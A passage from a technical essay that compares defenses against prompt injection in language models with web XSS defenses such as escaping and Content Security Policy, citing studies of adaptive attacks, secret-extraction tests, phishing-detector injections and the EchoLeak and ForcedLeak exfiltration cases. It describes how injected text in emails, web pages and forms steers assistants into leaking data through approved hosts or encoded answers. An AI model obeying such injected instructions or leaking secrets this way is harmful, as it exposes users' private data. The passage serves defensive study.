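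Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from image recognition, where training against a fixed set of attacks also failed, but generating new attacks against the model throughout its training helped. Guo and colleagues, at OpenAI, did this with GPT-5 Mini. Each training task pairs a simple rule, such as keeping a PIN secret, with a short program that checks whether the model followed it. A second model writes messages meant to make the first one break the rule, and revises them after each failure. The attacks get harder as the first model improves.

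A model could score well on such tasks by refusing everything, so the training also includes harmless requests that look forbidden. When the researchers left these out, average helpfulness on their safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

They then paid 127 people to attack the models, usually with a bonus pool of $510 for each combination of model and task type. The testers succeeded against the original GPT-5 Mini in 36.2% of their assignments and against the retrained model in 11.7%, although they made more attempts per assignment on the retrained one (an average of 52, up from 33). When a second copy of the model also checked the answers, they succeeded in 7.1%.

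This is much better evidence than a static score, but the testers attacked the same types of task the model had trained on. On OpenAI's static test with injections aimed at agents, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 44% to 100%, while on CyberSecEval 2, an outside benchmark, it rose only from 88% to 91%. When the researchers trained an attacking model against the finished model, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing.

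The retrained model did as well as before on science and mathematics, but its win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and its score for user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Before the retraining, repetition had made GPT-5 Mini more robust and slightly less capable. After it, add-ons like repetition improved robustness little and reduced capability more, and some made the model both less robust and less capable.

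Instruction rankings in commercial models have had a mixed record. Narisetty and colleagues cite success rates of 68% and 75% for existing attacks on GPT-4o mini, which was trained to follow such a ranking. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes the boundary as brittle in recent evaluations of proprietary models.

### Escaping on the web

Output encoding, or escaping, has a much better record on the web when developers use it correctly. It fails mostly when developers write their own version, apply it in the wrong place or leave it out.

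Server-side frameworks come with standard escaping, but in 2021 browsers had no equivalent for scripts that build parts of a page in the browser. Developers could use an outside library or write their own sanitizer, a function that removes or encodes dangerous characters. In *Hand Sanitizers in the Wild*, Klein, Barber and colleagues measured how well homemade sanitizers worked. They visited the 20,000 most popular websites with a modified Firefox that tracked text from the page's address to any place where it could run as script. For each sanitizer the text passed through, a program determined whether any input could get past it and still run.

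The researchers analyzed 705 different sanitizers on 1,415 sites and judged 88 of them (12.5%) insecure. They could still test 78 of those 88 on live pages, and confirmed a bypass for 40, which is 51.3% of those tested and 5.7% of all the sanitizers analyzed. For some of the other 38, the test script failed to run only because unrelated code interfered.

The flawed functions had ordinary programming mistakes. Some removed only the first copy of a dangerous character, and others blocked only a few of the page elements they should have. One removed the right things in the wrong order. Popular sites were no safer than less popular ones, and the affected sites included several banks. Among sites that hosted their own sanitizers, 9.9% had a vulnerable one, compared with 4.7% of sites that loaded them from another company.

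Missing sanitizers were a more common problem than bad ones. The researchers found 3,787 sites where text from the web address could reach a dangerous place, and 2,372 of them had exploitable paths with no sanitizer.

Most sanitizers were secure where they were used but could fail in another context. For example, a function that encodes only double quotation marks protects text inside double quotation marks, but stops protecting it if someone later rewrites the line with single ones. Only about a quarter of the sanitizers encoded everything OWASP recommends for their context. The rest weren't necessarily broken, because OWASP's list is stricter than many pages need, but copying one to another page would be risky.

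Even a professional sanitizer can fail if it parses a page differently from the browser. In *Parse Me Baby One More Time*, Klein shows this with a test conference on HotCRP, a site that manages paper submissions. The site shared its logins with real conferences, including several leading ones in computer security.

Applications can misplace marks in a similar way. A developer may mark the body of an email but forget the subject line, or paste a web page into the user's message because that is the easiest way to pass it on. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a wrong label can do more harm than no label, because providers train models to give text from privileged sources more influence. Better training therefore increases both the benefit of correct labels and the harm from wrong ones. Some messages also have no single correct label. When a user pastes in a stranger's email and asks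 for advice, the request should carry the user's authority and the email should carry none, but both arrive as one user message.

### What a browser must do and a model may do

Spotlighting would not be equivalent to escaping even if every developer put every mark in the right place. With correct escaping, an attacker's text has zero chance of taking effect as an instruction. This holds for every possible text, including those nobody has thought of yet, because the browser must follow its parsing rules.

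Spotlighting makes the model less likely to obey marked text, but it doesn't guarantee that $p(x)$ is zero for any text. A static test measures the average of $p(x)$ over the texts in the test. A low average doesn't rule out a text with a high $p(x)$, and an attacker needs only one. Nasr and colleagues found a working text in more than 95% of their cases, even though the average over the fixed attacks was about 1%.

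Escaping controls only what the browser does. Suppose the hostile comment on the recipe site says that the site is closing and readers should email their passwords to a certain address. The browser will display the comment as plain text, but a reader may still do what it says. Similarly, a language model that processes a marked email may still follow instructions in it.

Hines and colleagues compare spotlighting to old telephone networks, which sent control tones over the same line as the conversation but at different frequencies. The different frequencies prevented accidental interference, but callers learned to imitate the tones and make free long-distance calls. Telephone companies stopped this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Hines and colleagues would like a similar channel for language models but see no straightforward way to build one with current designs.

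### When a cheap reduction is worth having

The case for marking untrusted text is that it can help without guaranteeing protection. Google DeepMind's researchers argue that training and outside defenses together make attacks require more resources and push attackers toward methods that are easier to detect. *PARSE* (2026) calls spotlighting free and effective against obvious injections, but not against text that imitates the document around it. Narisetty and colleagues, who are skeptical of defenses inside the model, say only that these defenses offer no guarantee, and still consider them useful as part of a layered defense.

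Google DeepMind's version of spotlighting roughly doubled the number of tokens in the marked text, which typically added 100 to 200 tokens to a prompt. Marking a long report would add more tokens. The quality of email summaries hardly changed.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant processes a million emails, 100 of which contain a crude injection, and that 25 of the injections succeed without marking and 15 succeed with it. If marking adds 150 tokens per email and a million tokens cost one dollar, it costs $150 and prevents ten successful attacks, or $15 per attack prevented. That is a very good price if a successful attack leaks a customer's file, but a less impressive one if it only spoils a summary.

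By the same calculation, marking is worth less for a model that already resists crude attacks. If only 0.3% of the injections succeed without marking, as with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's fixed attack, even a perfect mark would prevent less than one success per million emails, at about $500 per success prevented. If an attacker can practice on a copy of the assistant, the results from adaptive attacks suggest that marking will prevent very little, however much a company spends on it. A company shouldn't treat marking as sufficient reason to let an assistant make payments.

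Nobody seems to have published a strong adaptive test of spotlighting on the leading models of late 2026, so a buyer can't look up the current benefit. But marking is easy to switch off, so a team can run the same attacks and the same ordinary tasks with and without it to see whether it still helps. The team should repeat the comparison whenever the model changes. For a well-trained model, the comparison may show that repeated marking now does more harm than good and should come out of the prompt.

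## What Content Security Policy achieved on the web

A browser always enforces the Content Security Policy (CSP) that a site sends, whereas a model may ignore the mark on an email. Most CSP failures therefore come from policies that permit too much. Because a site sends its policy to every visitor, researchers have measured these failures on a very large scale.

### How a policy limits script

Suppose the recipe site's escaping fails and a hostile comment reaches the page with its script intact. If the policy permits only scripts from the site's own files, the browser blocks this one because it is inline, meaning its code sits directly in the page. The browser also blocks a script file that a comment tries to load from the attacker's server, because the policy doesn't list that server.

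The same rule blocks the site's own inline scripts, and many sites have a lot of them. Developers can move that code into separate files, which may mean rewriting much of the site. Or they can add the keyword unsafe-inline to the policy, which lets every inline script run, including the one in the comment.

An allow-list policy lists the hosts whose scripts a page may run. A site that uses one company's maps and another's advertisements lists both companies' hosts, and the browser then accepts any script from either one.

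A nonce policy approves scripts individually. For each response, the server generates a new random value, the nonce, and puts it in the policy and on every script the developers included. The browser runs only scripts with the matching value. An attacker who hid a script in a comment last week couldn't have known today's value, so the browser won't run that script. A policy can also approve a script by its hash, a short fingerprint of its exact text, but the hash changes whenever a developer edits the script.

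Nonces cause trouble when one script loads another. An advertising script that fetches a second script from a partner's server usually doesn't have the nonce, so the browser blocks the second script. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum et al., 2016) proposed the strict-dynamic keyword, which extends a script's approval to the scripts it loads.

In report-only mode, the browser blocks nothing and reports violations to an address the site has chosen. A developer can try a policy on real visitors for a month, fix whatever it would have broken, and then enforce it.

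### What 26,011 policies permitted

Weichselbaum and colleagues searched a Google index of about 106 billion pages on a billion hosts. About 3.9 billion of the pages had a policy, but those pages belonged to only 0.16% of the hosts. A million of those hosts ran one of five e-commerce programs and shared a few policies. Removing duplicates left 26,011 policies.

An automated check looked for four faults in a policy: allowing inline script without a nonce, having no rule for plug-ins such as Flash (which could run their own scripts), containing an entry that allows any host, and listing a host that serves something an attacker can use.

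| Set of policies | Number | Inline script allowed | No plug-in rule | Any host allowed | Unsafe host listed | At least one fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distinct policies | 26,011 | 84.38% | 12.04% | 22.12% | 75.81% | 94.72% |
| Enforced and aimed at XSS | 22,425 | 87.63% | 9.4% | 21.48% | 79.17% | 94.68% |
| Strict | 2,437 | 0% | 14.28% | 0% | 41.65% | 51.05% |

The first row includes some policies that were never meant to stop XSS, because they ran in report-only mode or developers wrote them for other purposes. Leaving those out hardly changes the total.

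The researchers could bypass 1,244 of the 2,437 strict policies, which are those without unsafe-inline or an entry that allows every host. Of the policies they bypassed, 1,015 allowed an unsafe host and 348 lacked the plug-in rule, with some having both faults. Browsers have since dropped Flash, which removes most of the plug-in bypasses, but about 40% of the strict policies would still be bypassable because of the hosts they allow.

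All these rates are lower bounds, because the check covered only weaknesses that a program could find across the whole web, and many bypasses depend on the details of one application.

### Why longer lists were weaker

Attackers could misuse the unsafe hosts even though the hosts weren't malicious. For example, a weather service might offer its forecasts to other websites as a script and let each site name the function that should receive the data. An attacker who has found an XSS flaw on a site whose policy approves this host can request the script with harmful code in place of the function name. The browser runs that code because it comes from an approved host.

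Weichselbaum and colleagues found interfaces of this type, called JSONP endpoints, on 194,908 domains. They affected 968 of the 1,015 strict policies with an unsafe host. Another 101,330 domains hosted AngularJS, a popular programming library that evaluates expressions in a page. An attacker could load the library from an approved host even if the site never used it.

Neither of these harms the host that serves it, so the host's owner has no reason to remove it and may not know that other sites' policies depend on the host. Of the 15 hosts that appeared most often on the lists, 12 allowed a full bypass, and two more did if the policy also let the page run text as code. The check found no bypass on the remaining host. Several of the unsafe hosts belonged to Google.

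A typical policy listed 12 hosts (the median), and at that length the researchers could bypass 94.8% of policies. Very short lists were still fairly safe. Simple arithmetic shows why length matters so much. If each host has the same chance *p* of serving something unsafe, and the hosts are independent, the chance that a list of *n* hosts has at least one hole is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With *p* = 0.22, a list with one host has a 22% chance of a hole, a list with three has a 53% chance, and a list with 12 has a 95% chance. Real lists aren't independent, because the same popular hosts appear on many of them. But even if only one host in a hundred were unsafe, a list of 12 would have about an 11% chance of a hole. The longest list in the survey had 512 hosts.

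Attackers could bypass 68% of all distinct policies using only the ten hosts responsible for the most bypasses. Even if the owners of those hosts had removed every JSONP endpoint and copy of AngularJS, attackers could still have bypassed 66% through other hosts.

Narrower entries didn't help reliably either. CSP lets a developer approve one folder on a host instead of the whole host. But after a redirect, the browser checks only the host, because checking the folder too would create a privacy problem. Many large sites have pages that redirect visitors elsewhere, so an attacker can often get around the folder restriction.

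### Years of work on a list

*Complex Security Policy?* (Roth, Barron and colleagues, 2020) used the Internet Archive's stored copies of 10,000 popular sites to track their policies from 2012 to 2018. By December 2018, 1,032 sites enforced a policy, but only 421 used it to restrict scripts. The rest used CSP for other purposes, such as enforcing encrypted connections. Almost 90% of the policies that restricted scripts still contained unsafe-inline. The 2016 survey had suggested that some sites might be using the keyword temporarily while they rewrote their code, but there was little sign of that two years later.

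In November 2014, Airbnb began testing a Content Security Policy in report-only mode with 17 approved hosts. The list had grown to 21 by late March 2015, when Airbnb replaced it with an entry that accepted any host with an encrypted connection. An attacker can set up such a host for free. Airbnb began enforcing the policy that May and switched it off for about two weeks in the same month. By December 2017 it had changed the policy 222 more times, but only to update the hashes of its own inline scripts. Throughout that period, an attacker who found an XSS flaw could still have loaded a script from an outside server.

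In January 2018, Airbnb began enforcing a limited list of allowed hosts but withdrew it after three days. It restored the list in March and kept it, and by the end of the study the list had 33 hosts. A list that long may well have included an unsafe host, although Roth and colleagues didn't test for those.

A list can also become unsafe while nobody changes it. Of 373 sites that approved scripts by domain, 50 (13%) had at some point listed a domain that an outsider might have been able to take over or imitate:

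- On 15 sites, the domain had expired or had never been registered, so anyone could have bought it. The restaurant guide Zomato had one on its list for 39 days.
- On 11 sites, the domain seemed to be a typing error. The credit agency Experian had one for seven months.
- On 26 sites, the domain pointed to an address on a private network. Someone on the same café Wi-Fi as a visitor could have answered requests for it. Dropbox, whose policy was otherwise exemplary, had such an entry for three months.

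The count of expired domains is probably too low, because the researchers had registration records only from 2016 onward. Researchers have since also used hosts on CSP allow-lists to get data out of AI assistants.

Many operators never moved from testing to enforcement. Of 449 sites that tested a content policy in report-only mode, 130 (29%) went on to enforce one. Another 86 enforced CSP only for other purposes, and 233 never enforced any policy. The operators that stopped at testing learned that a content policy would have broken their pages and avoided that breakage, but their visitors got no protection against XSS from CSP.

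Others gave up after enforcing a policy. ResearchGate, a network for scientists, enforced 29 versions before it returned to report-only mode and then dropped CSP. Seventy-nine sites that had used CSP for at least a year no longer had a policy at the end of 2018. The researchers found violations of the last policy on archived pages from 15 sites that had stopped restricting content. On nine of those sites, another company's code was at least partly responsible.

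GitHub did much better. It started in 2013 with five approved hosts, including one for Google Analytics. GitHub then stopped using that service, moved all its scripts to its own domains, and eventually listed just one host. It never used unsafe-inline. GitHub controlled everything on the remaining host, so its policy no longer depended on what other companies served.

At the end of the study, only 40 sites had kept a policy without unsafe-inline or an entry allowing any host. Sixteen of these were adult sites with identical lists, apparently run by the same people. The operators had removed the incompatible code from one site, tested the policy there, and copied it to the others.

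### Errors in nonce policies

A nonce policy needs no list of hosts, but it works only if the server generates a new value for every response. Golinelli, Bonomi and Crispo (2023), in *The Nonce-nce of Web Security*, checked the 50,000 most popular sites for reused nonces. Of the 2,271 sites that used nonces, 598 (26.3%) reused one. On 561 of those, a visitor with no previous session received the same value as an earlier visitor. An attacker could visit such a page, copy the nonce, and attach it to a script in a comment.

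Some of these cases are harder to exploit than others. On 256 of the 598 sites, the cause was a cache, a server that stores copies of pages to deliver them faster. The cache sent out stored pages with their old nonces. An attacker can read such a nonce but can't add a script to the stored copy, and any new copy comes with a new nonce. The attacker therefore needs another kind of flaw, in which the page's own script mishandles outside text in the visitor's browser.

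On the other 342 sites, the server's own code repeated the nonce. The study doesn't report how many of those sites gave different visitors the same nonce, but the totals imply at least 305, or about 13% of all sites with nonces. A policy that shares a nonce across visitors is hardly better than one with unsafe-inline.

The 2016 survey would have missed this fault because it replaced every nonce with a placeholder to find duplicate policies. Golinelli and colleagues also found that 501 sites used shorter nonces than the standard recommends, but even those would be extremely difficult for an attacker to guess.

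A repeated nonce is easier to find and fix than a bad allow-list. A developer can find it by loading a page twice and comparing the values, and can usually fix it in the site's own code or cache settings. To check an allow-list of 12 hosts run by other organizations, the developer would have to search everything those hosts serve, and search again whenever one of them changed something.

Even a correct nonce policy leaves some gaps. If a developer's script contains text from a visitor, an attacker may be able to add code that runs with the script's nonce. Strict-dynamic lets an approved script load other scripts, so an attacker who can change the address it loads from can make the browser accept a hostile file. An attacker may also be able to change the page's appearance without running any script, for example to imitate a login form.

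Nonces also can't approve event handlers, the small pieces of code that developers attach to buttons and links. Roth, Barron and colleagues found 467 sites that never managed to remove unsafe entries from their policies, and 68% of them had event handlers on their start pages. Google had recommended such handlers for tracking clicks with Google Analytics.

### What developers found difficult

Roth, Gröber and colleagues interviewed 12 web developers with CSP experience for *12 Angry Developers* (2021) and watched them write a policy for a small note-taking application. Five said they used CSP mainly to limit XSS, and four mentioned security tests or consultants. The researchers concluded that, in the worst case, CSP was a box to tick after a security test.

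Three of the developers misunderstood how CSP works. Some thought it kept a hostile script from reaching the server, or that it only blocked connections to the attacker's machine. One believed it also prevented cross-site request forgery, a different attack in which a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send unwanted requests to another site. A developer who believes this might leave out the defense that does prevent request forgery.

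The developers' practical complaints help explain why so many policies stay permissive. Eight of the 12 said browsers supported CSP features inconsistently, and seven complained about differences in how browsers displayed CSP errors. They also had to deal with old code, scripts from other companies, separate teams working on one site, and false reports, including some caused by visitors' browser extensions. Online guides sometimes recommended settings that make a policy useless.

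Twelve volunteers can't show how common each of these problems is. But they all had experience with CSP, and about half had studied security, so the average developer probably understands CSP less well than they did.

### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

According to the 2025 *Security* chapter of the Web Almanac, a yearly survey of the web, 21.9% of sites had a CSP, up from 18.5% a year earlier. The two most common rules each appear in about half of all policies. The first tells the browser to upgrade to encrypted connections and the second controls which other sites may display the page in a frame, but neither stops an injected script.

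Among policies with a rule for scripts, 92% contained unsafe-inline, about 20% had a nonce, and about 10% used strict-dynamic. The 92% overstates the problem, because modern browsers ignore unsafe-inline when the policy also has a nonce. Developers often include both so that the site still works in very old browsers. Unsafe-inline therefore takes effect in at most about 80% of these policies, and probably in at least 70%. The comparable figure in 2016 was 87.63%, although that survey counted each distinct policy once and the Web Almanac counts repeated ones too.

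Report URI (2026), a company that sells CSP monitoring, found unsafe-inline in 46.8% of 170,057 policies in June 2026. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 92%, because the company counted all policies, including those with no rule for scripts. It found nonces in 24.7% of policies and strict-dynamic in 1.6%. The nonce share is higher than the Almanac's and the strict-dynamic share is much lower, so the two surveys probably cover rather different sites. In both surveys, most policies have no nonce. Neither reports how many of the nonces are new for each response.

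### Google's results with strict policies

The best evidence that CSP can stop real XSS flaws comes from Google, whose engineers published what happened to the bugs outsiders reported in 2018. Weichselbaum and Spagnuolo (2019), in *CSP*, use "strict" more narrowly than the 2016 survey did, for policies based on nonces. These are their results:

| Google domains | Valid XSS bugs reported | On pages with a strict policy | Blocked by the policy |
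|---|---|---|---|
| All sensitive domains | 69 | 20 | 12 (60% of those covered) |
| Most sensitive domains | 11 | 9 | 7 (78% of those covered) |

A 60% success rate is very good for a last layer, because the earlier defenses had already failed in each of these cases. Chrome's built-in XSS filter did far worse, since Google's reviewers found a bypass for every bug they examined. But the CSP sample is small, and 12 successes in 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%.

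The policies blocked 12 of the 69 bugs overall (17%) and 7 of the 11 on the most sensitive domains (64%). Most of that gap comes from coverage, because 20 of the 69 bugs were on pages with a strict policy, compared with 9 of the 11 on sensitive domains. At the time, Google enforced nonce policies on 62% of its outgoing traffic. Bugs seem to have been concentrated on pages without such a policy, perhaps because older and less maintained applications tend to have more bugs and weaker defenses. The share of traffic covered can therefore make the protection look broader than it is.

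Weichselbaum and Spagnuolo concluded that a second policy with an allow-list would have stopped the two bugs that got past the policy on the most sensitive domains. If a site sends two policies, a script has to satisfy both, so it needs the right nonce and an approved host. An attacker then can't get in through the host's unsafe files alone. But somebody has to maintain the list as well as the nonces, and Weichselbaum and Spagnuolo considered this combination very hard to deploy.

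Google had already tried both kinds of policy on one product. In February 2015 it began enforcing an allow-list policy on Google Maps Activities, an application with four million monthly users. The engineers had to make five major changes to the policy that year to keep up with the application and its libraries. The list grew to 15 long entries, and at least one still led to a JSONP endpoint, even though the engineers were specialists who knew about this weakness. When they switched to a nonce with strict-dynamic, they didn't have to rewrite any code, because the scripts already carried nonces. By the time they published the results in 2016, the new policy hadn't needed any changes.

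Google then extended this approach to most of its important applications. In *Google's Recipe for Scaling (Web) Security*, Weichselbaum (2024) reported that the company enforced strict policies on more than 900 applications, including internal ones, and on more than 90% of its most sensitive tier. Weichselbaum warned that a security team that files hundreds of requests for developers to add a CSP will probably get policies that attackers can bypass. At Google, shared programming frameworks set the policy for new applications, and security engineers add it to older ones, including 166 services in 2023. Google also monitors live traffic automatically to find applications that have lost their protection.

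Around 2020, Google was still finding more than 100 XSS flaws a year. By 2024, Weichselbaum reported almost no exploitable ones in the hundreds of applications built on the recommended frameworks. This result isn't due to CSP alone, because those frameworks also escape text automatically and use Trusted Types, a browser feature that restricts what scripts can insert into a page. Report URI's *Google chose CSP* notes that Google's homepage still runs its strict policy in report-only mode, so even Google hasn't finished moving to enforcement.

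Most organizations don't have Google's staff, and a safe default alone may not be enough. Roth, Gröber and colleagues cite an experiment in which 30 students built a page with a framework that enforced CSP from the start, and the default didn't seem to improve security. At Google, by contrast, the protection is part of the framework and somebody checks that it stays in place. Browsers enforced both Airbnb's and Google's policies. Visitors' protection depended on what the policy allowed and on whether somebody with enough time and knowledge maintained it.

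## Judging output validation and limits on where data can go

In some AI assistants, Content Security Policy (CSP) is one of the output checks. When a browser displays the model's answer, the policy limits where the browser may fetch images from. An output check can work without recognizing the attack, but it needs a definition of forbidden output that a program can apply, and some harms are much easier to define than others.

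### Four checks on one assistant

Suppose a hotel's booking assistant has a staff discount code in its system prompt, and a guest tries to talk the model into revealing it. An exact-match check blocks any answer that contains the code. A format check rejects any answer that doesn't follow a fixed structure, such as a room type, a date and a price. A second model can judge whether an answer gives away anything confidential, however it is worded. Limits on where data can go restrict links and images to the hotel's website, and email to the address on the booking.

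The second model's verdict is probabilistic, like a detector's. The other three checks are deterministic, but each covers only part of the harm. The exact-match check doesn't detect a false price, and the format check accepts one if it is a number. The destination limits don't help if the guest can see the code in the chat window.

### An adaptive attacker against nine configurations

Exact matching has one very strong result in its favor. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, which the company Swept AI published with the University of Michigan in April 2026, tested nine configurations of a chatbot. The researchers put three secrets in its system prompt: an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code. A second AI system played a hostile user. It sent ten messages per round, kept the five that came closest to a leak, rewrote them, and tried new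 approaches from a library of more than 40. The chatbot and the attacker both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters switched off.

A program scored each answer from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret and the rest for the chatbot's name and phrases copied from the prompt. In the long campaigns, the attack continued until an answer scored at least 0.9 or 500 rounds had passed. With no defense, the chatbot revealed everything by round 9.

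| Defense | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| Input screening (fixed patterns plus a model that looks for injections) | 39 |
| Written rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's message | 84 |
| Instruction ranking, written into the prompt | 247 |
| Repetition of the security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| Exact-match output filter | Did not break in 500 |
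| All of these together | Did not break in 500 |

The ninth configuration, the full stack without its output filter, leaked only small fragments.

The five defenses that broke did so suddenly, after many attempts that scored close to zero. None had fully failed after 25 rounds, so a team that stopped there would have thought much better of them. The order in which they broke is less reliable, because the researchers seem to have run only one long campaign per defense. A second run could easily reverse the two that broke at rounds 39 and 49. The instruction ranking was also just text in the prompt, so its failure at round 247 doesn't show how a model trained to rank instructions would do.

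The researchers also attacked three models with their normal safety settings but no added defense. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so within 300. Claude may be more resistant, but each model was both attacker and target in this test, so Claude may also have been the weaker attacker. The safest remedy is to keep credentials out of the prompt, as the paper recommends, because a model can't reveal a password it never received.

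### Why zero leaks is weaker evidence than it looks

The output filter blocked any answer that contained strings from the system prompt. The scoring program also searched for exact strings, ignoring case, so the filter had already blocked any answer that the program would have counted as revealing a secret. The result confirms that the filter worked as programmed, but it was almost certain before the first attack.

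The paper acknowledges that a reworded or encoded secret would pass the filter and not be scored as a leak. For example, if the hotel's assistant spelled out the staff code one letter at a time, the guest would have the code, but the test would record no leak.

The attacker also wasn't rewarded for answers that encoded the secret. It kept the attempts with the highest scores, and these answers scored zero, the same as refusals. It adapted well to the other defenses but could barely adapt to this one. A fairer test would detect leaks another way, such as by checking whether a person could work out the secret from the answer, and would reward the attacker for those leaks too.

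The number of attacks is also unclear. The paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, or 30,000 in all, but gives a total of 15,000. If the attacks were independent, no leaks in 15,000 would put the true rate below about 0.02% with 95% confidence, and no leaks in 30,000 would put it below about 0.01%. The discrepancy therefore matters much less than the overlap between filter and score. Swept AI sells AI security testing, and the paper recommends its product by name, so an independent replication would be welcome.

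The paper argues that output filtering works because there are only a few secrets to look for, while an attack can be phrased in unlimited ways. This is only half right, because each secret can also be expressed in a great many ways. A filter can undo common encodings before checking the output for secrets, which helps in the same way as making a firewall and an application decode requests alike. But it can't cover every encoding that a capable model can produce.

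An exact-match filter is still worth having for long random secrets. It blocks the leak when a model repeats its prompt, which is probably the most common kind of leak, and it takes almost no resources to run. It also avoids the false alarms that make detectors hard to use, because a random 30-character token practically never appears in an innocent answer. The filter is less suitable for a four-digit PIN because the same digits appear in prices and dates. It would block harmless answers, and an attacker who noticed which answers disappeared could learn something about the PIN. Attackers could similarly exploit how Chrome's XSS filter responded.

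### Format checks and the well-formed lie

A format check tests whether an answer has the required structure. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) tested one in a system that uses a language model to detect phishing sites, which are fake pages built to steal passwords. The owner of a phishing site controls everything the model examines and can hide text in it that visitors never see.

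The InjectDefuser defense has three parts. Its prompt marks the page as untrusted, a lookup supplies the real web addresses of known brands, and a format check examines the model's verdict. The check requires certain fields with certain types of value and allows no others. It repairs small mistakes and treats large ones as a sign of manipulation. One injected text told the model to answer as a police dog, with a bark in place of "true" or "false", and a format check easily catches such an answer.

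The researchers made 2,000 fake login pages with injections and created 225 more test pages by adding injections to 25 real phishing sites. They measured false alarms on 250 legitimate websites.

| Model | Attack success, made-up pages: basic prompt | InjectDefuser | Attack success, real phishing sites: basic prompt | InjectDefuser | False alarms: basic prompt | InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
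| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 0.3% | 52.0% | 8.9% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 26.1% | 70.2% | 25.8% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 61.7% | 77.8% | 48.0% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 36.7% | 67.1% | 20.4% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

InjectDefuser helped every model, but it made Gemma flag a quarter of the legitimate sites. On GPT-5, the attack success rate was about 30 times higher on real sites than on made-up pages. The test on real sites used only three of the five kinds of attack, including the most successful one, which may explain part of the gap.

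Most of the improvement probably came from the other two parts of InjectDefuser. Koide and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the system failed to return the verdict "phishing", including when it refused or gave a malformed answer. Under that rule, rejecting a malformed answer doesn't stop the attack, because there is still no verdict, so a format check could lower the attack success rate only by repairing the answer. A company can do better by treating a page as suspicious whenever the model's answer about it breaks the format, since a legitimate login page shouldn't cause that.

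The most successful attacks left the output format intact. Hidden text presented the page as something harmless, such as a university's security training, and the model returned a verdict of "not phishing" with a plausible explanation. With the basic prompt, this worked 58.3% of the time on GPT-5 and 97.3% on Grok. A format check would accept such an answer because "false" is one of the two permitted values for the verdict.

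In a smaller test, the researchers asked models only to name the brand that a page imitated. Some models named an organization that existed only in the injected text. That answer would pass a check that requires only a short piece of text. It would fail a check against a list of known brands, but so would any real brand missing from the list.

None of the attacks were tailored to the defense, so a determined attacker should succeed more often than these rates indicate. However, Koide and colleagues searched real phishing sites for this kind of injection and found no clear examples.

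### Checking a proposed action

An assistant's proposed action also has a format, consisting of a tool and the details to pass to it, and a program can inspect both before the action runs. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested this with an agent that had working email, chat and file access and a small cryptocurrency wallet. Without the defense, between 10.7% and 29.6% of 169 attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

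Zhao and colleagues then gave the agent an input filter and a program that allowed each proposed tool call, blocked it or sent it to a person for approval. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the model, no attack succeeded. The undefended rates imply that between 18 and 50 of the attacks would otherwise have worked. The defense interrupted 1.00% of 899 harmless tool calls, or about nine. The researchers built it with this benchmark in mind and warn against treating it as general protection.

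*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes INTACT, a program that checks an agent's actions on web pages and allows an action only if the element on the page supports it. INTACT blocks clicks on a heading that isn't part of a link or button, whatever instruction the heading contains. It also shows the model one element at a time, so a hostile advertisement can't influence what the model does with the checkout button.

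Iqbal tested INTACT on copies of 1,091 real pages with added attacks. An ordinary agent planned the attacker's action in 73.1% of cases, compared with 12.8% for an agent using INTACT. Each of those remaining plans needed the user's consent to proceed, so protection in these cases depends on whether the user reads the request, as with any confirmation screen. Keeping the elements apart disrupted 3.7% of ordinary tasks.

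### A second model as judge

Of the four checks, only a second model could recognize a paraphrased secret. In the human test by Guo and colleagues, adding a second model as a judge cut the testers' success rate by about two fifths, which is useful but far from a guarantee.

In the Swept AI study, input screening, which included a model that looked for injections, broke before any other defense. That gives some reason for caution about using a model to judge outputs. Such a judge is harder to reach, because the attacker can't write to it directly. But an attacker who controls the first model's answer also controls what the judge reads, and can try to make the answer look innocent. The study suggests adding a judge to an exact-match filter, so that the judge catches some reworded leaks while the filter still stops every exact copy, but it didn't test this combination.

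### Four leaks through approved addresses

Many leaks from AI assistants carry private data out in the address of an external image, so several companies limited which addresses their assistants could load images from. Researchers have since found ways around those limits in well-known products.

Aim Security found EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public information. An outsider sent an employee an email, which Copilot later retrieved while answering a question about something else. Microsoft's detector missed the injection because the email was worded like a normal request to a colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognized only one of the two common ways to write them. The CSP blocked images from the attacker's server, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams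 service that fetched outside addresses on request, and this service passed the data on without the employee clicking anything.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Reddy and Gujral also describe later changes that strip links and images of this type from outside content.

ForcedLeak affected Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. An outsider could put an injection in a company's online contact form, and it took effect when an employee asked the agent to process new inquiries. Salesforce had a CSP that limited where images could load from, but Willison (2025) points out that it still allowed a domain whose registration had expired. The domain cost as little as $5, according to The Hacker News (2025). Researchers at Noma Security registered it and received customer data there during their test.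 Salesforce recovered the domain, corrected the policy and began checking every address in its agents' output against a separate allow-list.

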